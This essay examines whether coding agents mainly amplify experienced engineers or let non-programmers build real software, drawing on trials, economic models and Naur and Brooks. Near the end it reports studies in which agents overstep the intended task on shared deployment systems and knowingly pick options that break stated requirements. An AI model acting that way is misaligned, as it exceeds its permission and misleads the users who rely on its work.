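# Whether coding agents amplify skilled engineers or let amateurs build real software

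## What coding agents do and what is disputed

A coding agent is an AI system that builds and changes software from instructions in ordinary language. It reads the project's files, writes code, runs it and fixes what fails, often over dozens of steps, before reporting back. The best-known agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in 2025. In *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, software engineer Simon Willison (2026) calls the ability to run code as well as write it "the defining feature" of these tools, since it lets them test and correct their own work without a person guiding every step. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from his blog.

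Coding agents now do much of the code writing that used to take years to learn, and people in the industry disagree about who benefits. Some think agents mainly amplify the skills experienced engineers already have, while others think people who cannot program can now build real software. Both could be true, and much of the dispute is about what counts as building and what counts as real. Knowing what happens in a session and what happens to the code afterwards helps explain the disagreement.

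### One session, step by step

A person can ask a coding agent to "fix the failing tests" without naming a file or typing a command. Tests are small programs that run a piece of the software and compare the result with the expected one. According to Anthropic's user guide *How Claude Code works*, the agent might then run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, search the project for the files involved, read and edit those files, and run the tests again.

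A coding agent combines a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text, with a harness, an ordinary program that can open files and run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces how the two work together in OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool request, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times until the model produces a plain message and control returns to the user. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's description file, and the agent reports that it has added one. The user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and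 a new round starts with the whole earlier exchange attached.

In a long session, that ever-longer text can fill the context window, the limit on how much a model can take in at once. The harness then replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost, and advises users to keep standing rules in a separate file that the agent loads every time. A beginner who doesn't know about the context window will notice only that the agent has stopped following a rule from an hour ago.

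The user can interrupt the agent at any time, correct it, or ask for a plan before it changes anything. Claude Code's manual setting requires the user's permission before each file edit and command. Recent versions instead default to a setting in which an automatic filter blocks actions it rates as risky and allows the rest. The agent also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version, but it cannot undo changes to outside systems such as a live database.

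At the end, the person accepts the result or sends it back. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an agent asked for a "like" button reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns a button that should work. The tests can show whether it is the button the person wanted only if somebody wrote that requirement into them. So the person still makes most of the decisions about what to build and leaves most of the decisions about how to build it to the agent.

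### From autocomplete to unattended agents

The first widely used AI coding tools did much less than agents do. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recalls in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that when he started on it in 2024, the models were capable only of "fancy autocomplete", where the programmer typed a little code and the tool finished the line. Many people next used chatbots, which would write a whole function on request, but the user had to copy the code into the project, run it and paste any error message back into the chat.

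James Russo (2026), in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, describes going through the later stages as an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen. Autocomplete made him faster, but he was still typing code in his usual editor. From about July 2024 he had a chat-based agent in the editor Cursor write most of his code. He moved to Claude Code in late 2025 and stopped approving each action by hand around March 2026. He now runs five to ten sessions at once and has not written a feature's code himself for at least a year.

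Some agents, such as OpenAI's Codex cloud and Google's Jules, both from May 2025, work on a task while the user does something else. Willison likes to start several at once, often from a phone, and collect the results a few minutes later. This way of working has spread beyond enthusiasts. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed OpenAI's records of Codex use and found that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Between January and June 2026, the share of individual users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. Those hours are automated estimates and don't measure whether the agent succeeded.

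OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 74% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering tasks, when it released the model in September 2026. Newer models followed in November. According to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, Astra can also install and test programs and troubleshoot problems it sees on a screen. In Codex, it keeps notes that remain available after its context window fills, so it can still refer to requirements from early in a long job.

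The claim that amateurs can build software became plausible because a coding agent needs only a request, whereas a tool that finishes lines of code is useless to someone who cannot start one.

### How a change becomes a product

When an online shop charges the wrong sales tax, an engineer on a professional team corrects the calculation in a private copy of the code and saves the correction as a commit, a labelled change that the team can inspect or reverse later. The engineer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commit into the shared version. In a code review, a colleague reads the diff (a line-by-line list of what changed), asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. After merging, the team publishes a new version, called a release, and deploys it by installing it on the computers that serve customers. Someone then has to maintain the software for years.

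Agents can take over any part of this work. Russo talks through a plan with the agent, which then writes the code, runs the checks and opens a pull request. He reads the diff as he would a colleague's. He uses a friend's term for this arrangement, the "implementation sandwich", in which thick layers of human planning and checking surround a thin layer of automatic code-writing.

On Replit, a browser-based service, the user types a sentence and the agent designs, writes, tests, deploys and hosts the application, as Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself* describes it. Somebody with an idea can have an app on the internet before any human has read its code. They can ask for a review, and Willison advises beginners to do so before they share their work, but they have to know that reviews exist.

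The outward signs of careful work have also become much less reliable. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), Willison says he can now produce a project with a hundred commits, good documentation and thorough tests in half an hour, and that it looks identical to one made with great care. He would rather know that a project's maker has used it every day for two weeks.

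### Vibe coding

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post, which Willison (2025) reproduces in full in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. Karpathy described a way of coding in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change the tool proposed and no longer read the diffs. He pasted error messages back without comment, and if a bug would not go away, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it did. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

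People soon stretched the term "vibe coding" to cover any programming with AI help. In *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what "vibe coding" means*, Willison (2025) objected to two forthcoming books that used the term in their titles, one with a subtitle promising production-grade software. He defines vibe coding narrowly, as building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and informal sources, found both usages. Under its minimum definition, a person states the intent in natural language and a model writes and revises the code. The strict definition adds that the person does little or no line-by-line review and judges the output mainly by how it behaves. The strict definition is more useful because anyone can check whether somebody read the code.

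Experts also practice vibe coding in this sense. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy mentions vibe coding a tokenizer in the programming language Rust, which he would otherwise have had to learn in more depth. A tokenizer cuts text into the units a language model processes, and he knew very well what one should do. A first-time user who accepts every change follows the same procedure with much less knowledge to check the result against.

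At the other end are professionals who use agents and still answer for the outcome. In *Vibe engineering*, Willison (2025) half-jokingly proposed the title as a name for such work, though "agentic engineering" has since become the more common term. His rule in 2025 was never to commit code that he could not explain to somebody else. By May 2026 he admitted, unhappily, that the line between the two ends had blurred. He no longer reviews every line even of production code, because the agent keeps getting simple jobs right. He treats its output like a service from another team, reading the documentation, using it, and looking inside when something breaks. He also sees a danger in this, since each success makes it easier to trust the agent when it is wrong. If reading the code no longer separates professionals from amateurs, the remaining difference is knowing which code needs reading.

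### The two claims

Willison also calls agents "amplifiers of existing experience". He says that people who know what they are doing can work much faster with them, while his own conversations with agents would be "moon language" to most people. This view rests on the argument that once code is easy to produce, the hard parts are asking for the right thing, noticing when the answer is subtly wrong, and keeping the product secure and easy to change after release. Engineers learn to do these things through years of mistakes, and much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully put into words. Russo adds that agents approach senior-level work on bounded tasks with clear direction, but are bad at noticing when old code needs restructuring rather than one more change on top.

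Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, is among the strongest defenders of the view that agents let amateurs build real software. After some fifteen years of making programming easier to learn, he told Platformer in mid-2026, "You don't need to code anymore." He rejects the common objection that amateurs can make a prototype but cannot maintain it. He argues that an agent can collect users' feedback, fix faults and add features in a continuous loop, so "maintenance is no longer an issue", and that security is no longer a big one. More generally, he believes AI could solve any problem it could create.

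Neither side denies that a beginner can get a program to run, and Willison says he could not be happier if vibe coding lets millions of people make their own tools. In an April 2026 talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that vibe coding raises the floor for everyone, while agentic engineering preserves the quality bar of professional software. The two sides disagree about whether agents can also do the work that remains after the code exists. Alex Ewerlöf, a veteran developer, thinks they cannot, at least where a fault loses money or kills people. In *Coding is NOT solved* (2026), he argues that a person cannot be responsible for something they do not understand, and that an AI system cannot be held to account at all. He accepts leaving the code unread for personal software, proofs of concept and throwaway automation.

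The examples offered to show that coding agents let amateurs build real software are weaker than the claim. Masad points to Replit's own staff, who have built replacements for most of the company's analytics products, but they work at a software company. Cherny told an audience in June 2026 that Claude Code was "democratizing" the writing of software, Fortune (2026) reports, and he told Platformer that everyone on his team now codes, including the designer and the product manager. But they work alongside the tool's inventor, and their manager, another of his examples, was returning to code after 15 years away. Cherny also calls coding solved only for the kind he does, on fairly new and simple projects, and says models still make mistakes on big customers' large, complicated ones. Masad and Cherny both sell coding agents, while Willison, Russo and Ewerlöf are experienced engineers with their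 own reasons to hope that experience stays valuable.

### How researchers measure the gain

Most writing about vibe coding is testimony. The review by Siddeeq and colleagues covers 146 sources that deal with it directly, and only 58 of those are empirical studies or tool evaluations. The rest are mainly experience reports and opinion pieces.

Randomised trials give the strongest evidence on cause and effect. Chance decides who gets the agent, or on which of their tasks people may use it, so talent and enthusiasm don't affect the assignment. If the group with the agent does better by more than luck would explain, the agent is the reason. But trials are often small and short, the tool may be out of date by the time the results appear, and a trial on professionals doesn't show how amateurs would have fared. In a matched comparison, researchers take developers who chose to adopt an agent, find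 others who looked similar beforehand, and compare how each group's output changed. This can cover thousands of people over months of real work, but researchers can match only on what they can see. If developers tend to adopt an agent in the week a big project starts, their output will rise for both reasons, and the whole rise will look like the agent's effect. Usage data, the logs of what people did with a tool, cover the most people but have no comparison group, so they cannot show what those people would have managed without it.

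Johnston and colleagues, all of whom have OpenAI affiliations, report from Codex usage data that use is growing faster among "non-developers" than among developers. But these labels don't reliably separate amateurs from professional programmers, because an automated classifier assigned them based on users' requests and counted any software development as developer activity. A shopkeeper who spent a month building an app with Codex would be classed as a developer, and a programmer who mostly had it draft memos would be classed as a non-developer.

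## Three effects on skill gaps: amplification, levelling and access

A coding agent can help everyone who uses it and still change the gap between beginners and experts. Amplification means the agent adds more, in absolute terms, to the output of skilled people than to that of unskilled people. Levelling means it raises the output of less skilled people by a larger percentage. Access means people who previously couldn't build software can now build some. All three effects can occur in the same workplace at the same time.

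### A worked example

Suppose an expert finishes 10 features in a month of 160 working hours, a novice finishes 2, and a newcomer who cannot program finishes none. All three then start using a coding agent, and the next month the expert finishes 15, the novice 4 and the newcomer 3. Suppose also that nobody will pay for a product unless it has 12 features by the end of the month.

| | Before | After | Added | Percentage gain | Reaches 12? |
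|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 15 | 5 | 50% | Yes |
| Novice | 2 | 4 | 2 | 100% | No |
| Newcomer | 0 | 3 | 3 | Undefined | No |

The novice's output doubled from 2 features to 4, while the expert's rose by half, from 10 to 15. This is levelling in relative terms, because the expert used to finish five times as much as the novice and now finishes less than four times as much. It is amplification in absolute terms, because the expert's lead grew from 8 features to 11. A manager deciding whom to put on a project will care more about the size of that lead, while a novice deciding whether the agent is worth the subscription will care more about the doubling.

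Amplification and levelling can occur together over a wide range of outcomes. If the expert adds 5 features, a novice who adds more than 1 but fewer than 5 has the larger percentage gain, yet the gap between them widens. In general, both effects occur when the novice's gain divided by the expert's gain is below 1 but above the ratio of the novice's starting output to the expert's, here 0.2. The lower that starting ratio, the wider the range.

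Percentage gains matter more if they repeat. If an expert started with five times a novice's output, and each new generation of agents doubled the novice's output and raised the expert's by half, the absolute gap would grow through the fourth generation and the novice would overtake the expert in the sixth. Real gains are unlikely to repeat so regularly, but a person can see amplification today and expect levelling eventually without contradiction.

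The result also depends on how many features a product needs before customers will buy it. If they require 12, only the expert gains a business, because the expert fell short of that number before and can now reach it with the agent. If they require 4, only the novice gains one, because the expert could already build that many. The newcomer shows the access effect but can build only 3 features, which is too few to sell in either case but may be enough for a private tool.

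### What a study can detect

Researchers rarely see the whole table because many trials just time everyone on the same task. In the example, the novice's time per feature falls from 80 hours to 40, and the expert's from 16 to a little under 11. The novice saves more time, both in hours and as a percentage, but these timings don't show the growing gap in monthly output. The expert saves only about five hours per feature but does so fifteen times a month, and a trial with one task counts that saving once.

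Graded tasks have a similar problem. An expert who would score 95 out of 100 without help can gain at most five points, so a test with a maximum score tends to show levelling even if the agent would help the expert a great deal on a harder task.

Studies that count output over months can show both amplification and levelling if the researchers publish the starting levels. Percentage changes for each experience level alone don't show whether the gap widened or narrowed.

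The access effect, on people who could not program before, is the hardest to study. A percentage gain from zero is meaningless, and neither usage data nor trials on professionals can measure the effect. Researchers would have to recruit people who cannot program, give an agent to a random half of them, and see who ends up with a working program. Averages also hide how many people passed a given threshold. An average of 3 features across ten newcomers could mean that one person reached 12 and nine stopped at 2.

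### Levelling in customer support

The best-known evidence of levelling comes from customer support and predates coding agents. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 workers, most in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small businesses for a large American software company. From late 2020 the company gave some of them an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It monitored the chat and suggested replies or relevant technical documents. Workers could copy, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average followed 38% of them.

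The company could train only a few people at a time, so workers got the assistant in different months. The researchers compared each worker's change in output with that of colleagues who did not yet have the assistant. Managers chose who went first, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, an increase of about 0.3 on a base of 2. The least skilled fifth resolved 0.5 more per hour, a gain of 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Workers in their first month resolved 0.7 more per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. The gap therefore narrowed in absolute terms as well as in percentages, unlike the gap in the worked example. The best workers also resolved a slightly smaller share of their issues, and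 their customer satisfaction fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best workers. Its makers had given extra weight to top performers' chats when they trained it, so it suggested techniques that top performers already used but struggling workers often didn't. Workers seem to have retained some of what they learned. During outages, those who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

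The researchers also had to rule out regression to the mean, which can look like levelling. If you sort people by their recent results, some at the bottom have just had a bad few months and will improve anyway, while some at the top will slip back. But in the raw data, output rose at every skill level, including the top, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the result.

A later randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba had similar results. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that an AI assistant raised customer ratings most for the weakest support workers. The top fifth got lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. Those workers spent longer away from a chat when they used the assistant, which may have disrupted a routine that already worked.

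Everyone in both studies already had the job, so neither could have found an access effect.

### Advice and delegation

These results can't be assumed to apply directly to coding agents, which carry out the work themselves. Quispe and Xu (2026) point out in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* that the earlier economic studies of AI at work, including field experiments in which newer programmers gained most from autocomplete, tested tools that only make suggestions.

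A suggestion supplies missing knowledge, so it does little for someone who would have thought of it anyway. But experts usually lack time more than knowledge, and an agent saves them time by doing the work. For example, an engineer might know exactly how to restructure a payment module but have put it off for a year because it would take a week. This engineer doesn't need advice, but would benefit greatly from an agent that does the job. A novice who delegates the same job also gets a finished module without having to understand advice first, but may be unable to tell whether it is good.

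*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models this difference formally. In the model, people solve the problems that fall within their knowledge and can take harder ones to somebody who knows more, which uses up that person's time. The least knowledgeable people gain most from AI that can only advise, because it answers the questions that stop them and does not compete with them for routine work. AI that can also do the work favours the most knowledgeable people, who can direct cheap AI workers and save their own time for hard problems. Ide and Talamàs warn that the findings from customer support may not extend to AI that works independently.

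Their model also complicates the case for amplification. If the autonomous system knows as much as the people who used to give advice, the least knowledgeable gain too, since they now have an expert to ask at low cost. People whose knowledge is close to the system's lose. The model is a theory of wages in a very simplified economy, and it doesn't cover maintenance or bugs. But it allows for agents that help senior engineers and complete beginners while leaving the competent programmers in between worse off, a possibility that a straight choice between amplification and levelling omits.

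How much an agent narrows skill gaps depends on how much its results vary with the skill of the person directing it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a mathematical study of how people come to rely on AI, represents this with a weight, *w*. When *w* is zero, the quality of the AI's work depends only on the AI, so a novice and an expert get equally good results. When *w* is one, work done with AI is exactly as good as the user's own. Masad's claim that nobody needs to code any more implies a low *w* for software, and Willison's description of agents as amplifiers implies a high one. The value probably varies with the software, from close to zero for a packing-list app to much higher for a bank's payment system.

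### Which parts of the job agents remove

If an agent does part of a job, the effect on everyone else depends on which part. The general theory of automation in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which nearly anyone can do and some of which need training. A worker must be able to do every task that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies. Automating the easier tasks makes the remaining work more expert, so fewer people qualify and pay rises, while automating the hardest tasks lets more people qualify and lowers pay.

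Autor and Thompson's main example compares two kinds of clerk. Computers took over much of the routine work of both, leaving accounting clerks with problem-solving that needs training and inventory clerks mostly with counting and stocking. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks and bookkeepers in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They rated the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. This measure is crude but predicts pay well.

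*Beyond Job Displacement* (2025), a follow-up essay by Autor and Thompson, applies their theory to programmers who use tools such as GitHub Copilot. For senior engineers, the tool takes over easier work like boilerplate, looking up syntax and routine debugging, and leaves design and the harder problems. For junior engineers, it takes over writing working code, which was the expert part of their job. Autor and Thompson therefore expect senior pay to rise and entry-level pay to fall, possibly with more entry-level jobs for people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

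There is a good case that agents go further and remove the expert part of the work for nearly everybody. The need to write code kept most people out of software. Agents have also improved quickly at repairs. Quispe and Xu report that the best AI systems could complete about 2% of the jobs in a test of real repairs to existing projects in late 2023 and more than 70% in May 2025, although the test changed somewhat in between. If agents can also handle security and upkeep, as Masad says they already do, little is left to stop amateurs from building software.

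The opposing argument is that code was only the most visible barrier, since somebody still has to decide, for instance, what the program should do when two customers buy the last item at once. The bundling assumption matters a lot here, because in Autor and Thompson's model a worker who cannot do one of the remaining tasks produces nothing in that job, however much the machine does. (Economists' weak-link models, in which the worst component limits the value of the whole product, are similar.) An agent could take over nineteen of a job's twenty expert tasks without helping an amateur do the job, and then make the job possible for that amateur once it could also do the twentieth.

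I think the disagreement mostly goes away if the bundle belongs to the product instead of the profession.

A household budget tool has one user and holds nobody else's data, so once an agent writes the code, the hardest remaining task is describing what you want. An online shop still needs somebody who can protect card details and restore the site when it fails at night. Agents may therefore have already taken over the expert part of making a personal tool, but only the easier part of running a commercial product. If so, the same theory would explain both the access effect and amplification.

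The theory is also limited because, in its model, any two people who qualify for a job produce the same amount. It explains who can enter a job and what they earn, but not why the expert in the worked example finishes 15 features and the novice 4.

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) examined how far AI can help people do work outside their own field. The experiment, at the British fintech firm IG, compared three groups of employees writing articles for the company's website. According to Fortune, these were web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, marketing specialists who didn't, and data scientists and software developers whose work was unrelated. Everyone planned an article and then wrote it, some with the company's AI tools. With AI, the marketers nearly matched the regular writers at developing ideas, but expertise still mattered in the writing,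 where the technical staff gained little (Business Report, *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*). These participants still had to produce the article themselves with AI help. A coding agent does much more of the production, so the limit may be different in software, perhaps in checking the result.

### Two hard cases

If a senior engineer who has written Python for fifteen years but never used Rust ships a Rust program with an agent, the agent both levels and amplifies. Karpathy's tokenizer was a project of this kind. The agent has a levelling effect among Rust programmers, because it lets a beginner nearly catch up, and an amplifying effect among programmers in general, because it puts an expert further ahead. The access effect doesn't apply, even though the engineer's Rust output goes from nothing to something, because that effect concerns people who could build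 no software at all. Anyone claiming that agents level or amplify therefore has to specify the skill by which they rank people.

Quispe and Xu measured whether developers work in more programming languages after adopting Claude Code. They followed 5,346 developers on GitHub over 28 months and dated each one's adoption by the first commit that listed Claude Code as a co-author. In that month, developers worked in 2.5 more languages than a comparison with later adopters would predict, against a usual average of 0.9. They also took up 1.2 more languages that they had never used before, roughly four times the normal rate. About two-thirds of the rise in languages remained when the researchers left out commits co-authored by Claude. Developers may have continued in the new languages by themselves, or some of the agent's work may have been unlabelled.

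After adopting Claude Code, developers who had previously kept to a few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists. Quispe and Xu argue that specialists have more unfamiliar languages left to try, and can work in them if they know how to specify a job and check the result. In their model, a developer who can do neither gains nothing from delegating. If they are right, the agent amplifies general engineering skill and makes knowledge of a particular language matter less. A serious weakness is that someone may install Claude Code because they have just decided to write a Rust program, so the researchers describe their results as associations. They also don't claim that the developers learned the languages.

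The accountant is harder to classify. She knows which invoices need two signatures, how to split the tax on a partial refund and what to do with a bill that arrives after the books have closed, but she cannot write a script to enforce these rules. An agent can write it for her. This is the access effect, unless the long spreadsheet formulas she already writes count as software, in which case she could already write some software without the agent.

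Whether someone who knows accounting but is not a programmer counts as skilled depends on whom you compare her with. She is a novice next to a programmer, but she has a large advantage over another non-programmer who knows no accounting. If that advantage helps her get more out of a coding agent, the agent is amplifying her domain expertise. Autor and Thompson's model does not fit her well because it ranks everybody on a single scale, where a person who can do a hard task can also do all the easier ones. She and the programmer can each do things the other cannot. Autor and Thompson use the single scale to keep the mathematics manageable, and they note that with several kinds of expertise some people could not be ranked against each other. Their main idea still fits her, since the agent takes over programming, the expert task that shut her out, and leaves her with the accounting rules, which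 she knows better than the programmer does.

She can check a good deal without reading any code. She can run the script on last quarter's invoices and compare the totals with figures she has already signed off, which would quickly expose a wrong tax rule. That test would not show her that the script keeps the company's bank password in a file anyone in the office can open. This gap in her checking may not matter if the script runs on her own computer and never logs in to anything, but it will if she sells the script to other firms.

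## Tacit knowledge and the skills that directing an agent requires

People arguing about skill with coding agents often lump together five abilities: writing code, designing systems, specifying what the software should do, verifying the result, and working with the agent itself. A person can have some of these and lack others, like an accountant who can check a script's totals but not where it stores the password.

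Suppose a tennis club wants a website where members can book courts. Writing code means producing the instructions that make the booking page work. Designing the system means deciding how its parts fit together, for instance whether the website and the front desk share one list of bookings. Specifying means saying how far ahead members may book and what happens when it rains. Verifying means checking whether the site works as intended, perhaps by trying to book the same court from two phones at once. Working with the agent means knowing things specific to the tool, such as how much to ask for at once and when a long session has begun to lose earlier instructions.

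Engineers usually have the first four together, because they learned to design, specify and verify while writing code. But a person can have one of these abilities without the others. The club's secretary, who had taken bookings on paper for twenty years, could specify the rules better than any engineer but could not design the database. Agents now do most of the code writing and much of the design, so if experience still helps, it must help mainly through the other abilities.

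### What people know but cannot say

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His example in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) was cyclists, who can keep a bicycle upright without being able to say how and may even believe a wrong explanation. Similarly, textbooks list the symptoms of diseases, but medical students cannot use the lists until they have practised at the bedside. Teaching cannot convey all of a skill, so learners have to acquire the rest by their own effort.

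He applied this to recognition as well as physical skill. People know a familiar face at a glance but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. This matters for agents because a request contains only what the user can put into words. An engineer may not think to write "keep the booking rules in one place", but will notice at once if the agent has copied them into four places. An engineer and a beginner could send the same one-line request and end up with different products, because the engineer would reject more of the agent's work.

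In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made a similar argument about whole programs. He thought the main product of programming was a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the code was secondary. A programmer who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify how it is built, and see how best to fit in a change.

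His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. One group had written a good one, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long design notes and personal advice from the first. Even so, in several major cases they proposed patches that ignored the compiler's structure and would have destroyed its simplicity, although the documentation discussed that structure at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the structure. Other programmers later took over without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

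Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone wants a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

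By that definition, a vibe-coded program is dead from the day it first runs, unless the agent counts as holding its theory. An agent can explain code, justify it and propose changes, but in a new session it has to work these out again from the files, which Naur thought impossible. His evidence was two cases he knew first-hand or had heard about from people involved, with no measurements. He also argued that a programmer's sense of which situations are alike cannot be written down as rules. Language models learn from examples, so that argument alone does not show that they could never acquire that sense. His remedy of starting again was expensive in 1985 and still is for a bank's software, but it is now cheap for something the size of a booking site.

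### Essential and accidental difficulty

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987) divides the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulties come from the nature of software, which is complex, invisible, constantly changing, and has to fit other people's systems and institutions. Accidental difficulties come from how people produce it, such as with awkward programming languages and slow computers. Brooks thought the great past advances had all removed accidental difficulties, and that the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

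Brooks's limit on how much a tool can raise productivity follows from arithmetic. If accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of the work, a tool that removes them completely can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *a*). If they take up half the work, output can at most double, and a tenfold gain is possible only if they take up at least nine-tenths. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, so the limit is less than double.

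Defenders of amplification can use this, since they also think the remaining difficulty is asking for the right thing. But two other passages in the essay support the opposite view. Brooks wrote that the most powerful contribution of expert systems, the rule-based AI of the 1980s, would be to give inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best ones, and he thought the gap between best and average practice was very wide. He also wrote that "the client does not know what he wants" and cannot fully specify a product before trying some versions of it, so he recommended rapid prototyping to address the essential difficulty. An agent lets a club secretary prototype this way, trying five versions of a booking site in a day.

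Brooks also assumed that tools would help people express decisions they had already made. A coding agent also makes some of the decisions, such as how to store the bookings and what to do when a payment fails, so his limit does not apply unchanged to agents. How much the user's knowledge matters now depends on how good the agent's decisions are and who notices the bad ones.

### The amplification argument, premise by premise

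The case for amplification rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. A request leaves many decisions unstated.
2. The agent fills the gaps with defaults.
3. Only someone who knows better will catch a bad default.
4. So the quality of the result depends on the user's knowledge.

The prompt "Build a site where members can book a court" does not specify what should happen when two members book at the same moment, whether members can see one another's phone numbers, or how long the club keeps the details of people who have left. The agent has to make each of these choices, even if it never mentions them.

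An agent can make up for part of what a request leaves out by asking questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client before starting work, and then had to build software that passed every acceptance test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking, and 75% when given the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% after asking.

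So asking questions helps a great deal, though the 6% probably exaggerates how badly an agent does without them. The tests required exact input and output formats, which the agent might have been able to learn only from the client, and a human customer would be more forgiving. The 49% and 67% probably overstate how well an agent would do with a real client, because the simulated client knew every requirement and a second AI system checked its replies before they reached the agent. Real clients are in the position Brooks described. *RealSWE* (2026), a test of agents on realistic user requests, similarly notes that people who ask for fixes and new features may leave out the behaviour they want because they do not see why it matters or have not worked it out themselves.

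Agents also often fail to ask for clarification. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examined vague instructions for running live systems and found that agents tended to act anyway, and were hardly more cautious when a mistake could do more damage. On shared systems that control deployment, traffic and capacity, the rate at which they overstepped the intended task reached 60–77%. A harness with a built-in tool for questioning the user helped. When agents do ask, they raise points that the user has already settled or that are irrelevant to the task. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that writes programs for the different possible answers to a question and compares how they behave to decide whether the question is worth asking.

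Missing rules are especially hard to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the constraints, such as which files the agent may open, in 48 tasks. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57 percentage points, which any user would notice. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected all the constraints fell by 73 points. This measure is harsh because it judges agents by rules that nobody told them, but it reflects the situation of a user who sees a finished job and does not know that a rule exists. The paper estimates that most of these violations would remain even if the agents got complete answers to the questions they asked.

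The other objection is that people can write their conventions into a project file of standing rules. This helps, and it can pass on expertise, because a beginner can copy an experienced engineer's file. However, an agent may not follow the file. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider an option that meets a stated requirement, then choose one that does not, for a reason they find acceptable. Naur's second group of compiler writers had the right structure in their documentation and still overlooked it. A borrowed file might also tell the agent never to store passwords as plain text, but it will not cover what is particular to the product, such as the club's rule about rain.

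Questions and project files therefore weaken the first two premises but don't remove them. They move decisions from the agent to the user, who then needs an answer. The club's secretary can say whether one member may hold two courts at once. But if the agent asks how the database should lock a court while somebody is paying, she will probably tell it to do whatever it thinks best, and it will use its default.

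The third premise covers only faults that stay hidden until something goes wrong, such as a missing backup. The secretary would soon notice a fault that shows up in ordinary use, such as a site that lets members book a court at three in the morning. The premise also assumes that the agent would not avoid the hidden fault itself, and that a second agent checking its work would not catch it.

Even if all three premises hold, the user's knowledge may not matter much where bad defaults are rare or do little harm, and many defaults match what most competent projects do.

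### Students who built apps without seeing code

If experience helped only by letting people read and correct the code, it should stop helping when they can't see it. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested 100 university students in Zurich without letting them see the code. They preregistered the study, publishing their questions and analysis plan beforehand.

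Each student took three tests. The first measured computer science achievement with twelve questions in pseudocode, which isn't tied to any programming language. For the second, students wrote an essay of 300 to 450 words explaining a technical concept to an educated non-expert. The third measured general reasoning with problems such as completing patterns and rotating shapes.

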